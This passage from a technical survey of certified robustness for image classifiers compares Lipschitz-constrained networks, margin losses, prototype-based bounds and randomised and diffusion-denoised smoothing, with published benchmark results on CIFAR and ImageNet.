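Once the extractor's Lipschitz constant is fixed, widening the feature margin between classes by 5% increases the certified radius by 5%, because extra stretching by the extractor cannot cancel the gain. The same restriction makes wide margins hard to get, because the features of two images can be no further apart than the images themselves.

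Ordinary cross-entropy also stops widening the margin once the loss is small. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) subtracts a multiple of the certificate from the loss of correctly classified images. In a 15-layer network, this raised certified CIFAR-10 accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 31.1% to 35.5% and lowered ordinary accuracy by one point. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) argues that such a term cannot keep raising every margin, because a network with a small Lipschitz constant has limited capacity. Its loss gives less weight to images that already have a large margin. That change alone raised certified ImageNet accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6% at a radius of 36/255, and from 16.9% to 18.7% at 108/255.

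### Letting the class vectors turn

Early 1-Lipschitz networks made the final layer orthogonal too. Their class vectors were perpendicular and had length 1, so they were √2 apart, and the certified radius was the logit gap divided by √2. But changing the direction of one class vector forces others to change as well, which Singla and colleagues expected to hurt most with many classes.

Their remedy, last-layer normalisation, keeps every class vector at length 1 but lets its direction vary. It divides each gap by the actual distance between the two vectors. When they also let the lengths vary, the vectors often grew long and the certificates shrank. The table gives their CIFAR-100 results for networks that differ only in the final layer.

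| Layers | Class vectors | Unaltered | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | perpendicular | 42.7% | 27.9% | 10.0% |
| 5 | normalised | 45.9% | 31.9% | 13.2% |
| 15 | perpendicular | 42.9% | 28.8% | 10.7% |
| 15 | normalised | 47.7% | 33.5% | 13.8% |
| 40 | perpendicular | 41.8% | 28.0% | 10.3% |
| 40 | normalised | 42.9% | 29.7% | 12.0% |

This is unusually clear evidence that the final layer matters, since better attacks cannot overturn this result. But wider spacing explains almost none of the 15-layer network's 4.7-point gain. With 100 classes, a simplex has a feature margin only 0.5% wider than perpendicular vectors, which would add about 0.05 points, judging by how fast certified accuracy falls between 36/255 and 72/255. The network's accuracy on unaltered images also rose by 4.8 points, so most of the benefit probably comes from a final layer that is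 easier to train.

The CIFAR-10 results support the same conclusion. With ten classes, a simplex would widen the margin by 5.4%, which by the same estimate would add almost one point at 36/255. Singla and colleagues saw no significant gain there.

Hypersphere embedding, which did not help adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack, normalises both the class vectors and the features. A Lipschitz network cannot safely normalise its features, because dividing a feature vector of length 0.1 by its length can magnify a small change tenfold.

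### The best certified networks

The table compares BRONet, the network from the 2025 paper on annealing, with the network from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). All radii are in the l2 norm.

| Images | Network | Weights | Synthetic training images | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
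| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

A separate LipNeXt model, trained for a larger radius, certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1 and correctly classifies 41.0% of unaltered images.

LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel instead of using convolutions, which take a lot of computation to keep orthogonal. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if it is a shift of this kind, possibly with its sign reversed. Their ablations cover the optimiser, the shifts, the padding and the activation, but not the final layer.

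As with adversarial training, data matters more than most design choices. Adding synthetic images to the training data of a LipNeXt with 256 million weights raised its certified CIFAR-10 accuracy by 6.0 points at 36/255 and by 11.6 at 108/255. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that each doubling of the training set added about 5% of certified accuracy, so further gains of this sort quickly require much more data.

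A certificate can also be wrong because of how a program computes it. A common algorithm approaches a matrix's largest singular value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and overstates the certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which one published certifier declared 98.42% of MNIST test images robust at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that radius. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) offers a replacement with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The new certifier's bound also multiplies the distance between two class vectors by the norms of the earlier layers.

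### A bound for radial-basis prototypes

Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, proved a different bound for a classifier that compares its input with learned points, called components. A component at the point q_k responds with strength

d_k = exp( −‖x − q_k‖ / σ_k )

where σ_k sets how quickly the response fades with distance. A class score p is a weighted average of these strengths, and it can also count the absence of a component as evidence.

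When the scores use only present components, the proof is short. A change δ alters every distance by at most ‖δ‖, so it raises or lowers each strength by a factor of at most exp(‖δ‖/σ), where σ is the smallest σ_k. The ratio between two class scores can therefore shrink by at most exp(2‖δ‖/σ), and the prediction stands as long as

‖δ‖ < (σ/2) · log(p_y / p_j)

for every rival j. With σ = 1 and scores of 0.6 and 0.1, the certified radius is 0.90. The full theorems also cover absent components and squared distances.

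This bound applies to changes in the image only if the classifier works directly on pixels. Saralajew and colleagues note that with a feature extractor, the same analysis applies in feature space. As with the block penalty of Samanta and colleagues, extending the bound to the image would then require an extractor with a known Lipschitz constant.

They tested the pixel version on MNIST at a radius of 1. The first row is for an older classifier that has two prototypes per digit and its own certificate.

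| Classifier | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| older prototype classifier | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| components, ordinary margin loss | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| components, trained to raise the bound | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |

Training on the bound raised certified accuracy by 15 percentage points and lowered accuracy under attack by 5. Ranking these three classifiers by certified accuracy gives the opposite order from ranking them by accuracy under AutoAttack. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to repeated use of the triangle inequality, which makes the bound loose. They could not explain why all their shallow classifiers did well under attack, but a radius of 1 is modest for MNIST. Fooling the fragile softmax classifier that Szegedy and colleagues trained on raw pixels took changes averaging 0.062 per pixel, an l2 length of about 1.7.

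### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each one and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. As Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, restate it, the winning label cannot change within the l2 radius

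r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities that a noisy copy gets the most common and the second most common label. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If all the other votes go to one rival, the formula becomes r = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 it gives:

| Votes for the winner | Φ⁻¹ | Certified radius |
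|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.16 |

This is because moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and after a short move the old and new clouds still overlap heavily. The worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. If it gives the winning class 90% of the votes, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the image, and the attacker must move the image that far to bring the vote down to 50%.

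Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz guarantee. After smoothing, Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the image, for any underlying classifier. The noise limits the sensitivity of the whole system, and the spacing of the class vectors matters only through its effect on the votes.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit, which caps the radius. If all of 10,000 copies get the same label, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.9993, and with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed 1.60. Using ten times as many copies raises the cap only to 1.91. According to *RRISE* (2026), using up to 100,000 copies for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image.

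### A denoiser in front of the classifier

Smoothing needs a classifier that works on very noisy images, and ordinary classifiers do not. One solution is to train the classifier on noisy images. Another is to denoise each copy before classifying it. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and classifier together count as one classifier. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues denoised the copies with a ready-made diffusion model, using the denoising step whose noise level matches σ.

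Uncertified diffusion purification runs many denoising steps, but this method denoises the image in one. *DensePure* (2022) instead ran a longer denoising process repeatedly and took a majority vote. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that additional steps lower accuracy on unaltered images because each step adds randomness.

A single cleaning step leaves errors, and the cleaned images differ somewhat from the classifier's training photographs. Hedayatnia and colleagues retrained the classifier on the noise that misled it most after cleaning. The table shows their comparison of certified accuracy in the l2 norm.

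| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| training on noisy images | 61.0% | 43.0% | 22.0% | – |
| training on attacks against the smoothed classifier | 74.9% | 63.4% | 39.6% | – |
| denoiser, ordinary classifier | 61.4% | 45.2% | 23.0% | 54% |
| denoiser, classifier retrained on cleaned images | 69.6% | 57.0% | 42.8% | 59% |
| denoiser, classifier retrained on the worst noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 46.6% | 64% |

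An ordinary classifier behind a denoiser performs as well as one trained on noisy images. Retraining the classifier raises certified accuracy far more, especially at large radii. The ImageNet figure in the last row comes from only 100 images, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points. The method certified 29% of the same images at a radius of 3.

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses the diffusion model itself to classify images, instead of a separate classifier. On CIFAR-10, this method beat the previous best by 5.6 points at a radius of 0.25 and 6.1 points at 0.5, using between 100 million and a billion network evaluations per image.

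### The two kinds of guarantee at equal radius

On ImageNet at an l2 radius of 1, the most direct comparison, smoothing is far ahead.

| | LipNeXt | Denoised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| certified accuracy | 22.4% | 64% |
| accuracy on unaltered images | 41.0% | 79% |
| work per image | one pass | 10,000 passes through denoiser and classifier |
| chance of a false certificate | none, if the program is sound | up to 0.1% per image |

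Part of the gap comes from the networks each method can use. Smoothing works with any pretrained classifier, and Hedayatnia and colleagues used a transformer. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

On CIFAR-10 the two are closer. LipNeXt certifies 68.6% of images at a radius of 72/255 (0.28), about level with the denoised system's 69.6% at 0.25. At 108/255 (0.42) LipNeXt certifies 55.8%, and the denoised system certifies more than that even at 0.5. LipNeXt is much more accurate on unaltered images, at 92.7% against 75.2%. It suits small radii and applications that need an immediate answer. A smoothed classifier's guarantee applies only to the vote, so it needs a vote on every image it labels, not just during testing.

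Each certificate holds for one norm, which is l2 for the best Lipschitz networks. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) gives the l-infinity version, in which the radius is half the logit gap divided by the Lipschitz constant measured in that norm. Gaussian noise certifies robustness to changes bounded in l2, and Laplace or uniform noise does so for l1, the sum of the absolute changes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists 59.4% for uniform noise on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 1, and 85.0% for its own method. The 85.0% figure uses a linear approximation of the network near each image, so it is proven for the real network only if the approximation error has a known bound.

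An l2 certificate also covers some l-infinity changes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives a change with l2 norm 55.4ε, so a certified l2 radius of 1 covers l-infinity changes of up to 4.6/255. The common radius of 36/255 covers only 0.65/255, which is less than one step in an 8-bit pixel value.

### How far proofs lag behind attacks

At an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network keeps 78.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and diffusion purification without certificates keeps 77.7% in the best re-test. Certified accuracy at that radius is about 63%, some 15 points lower, and LipNeXt is 23 points lower at a slightly smaller radius.

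The gap between these different systems may arise partly because networks built for certification are weaker and partly because the proofs miss robustness that exists. The MNIST prototypes show how large the second effect can be, since the same classifier has 15.2% certified accuracy and 62.8% accuracy under attack.

The gap is wider at the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255. An l2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover that budget, and the denoised system's certified accuracy is already down to 46.6% at a radius of 1. By mid-2024, adversarially trained networks with altered features had reached 72.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same l-infinity budget.
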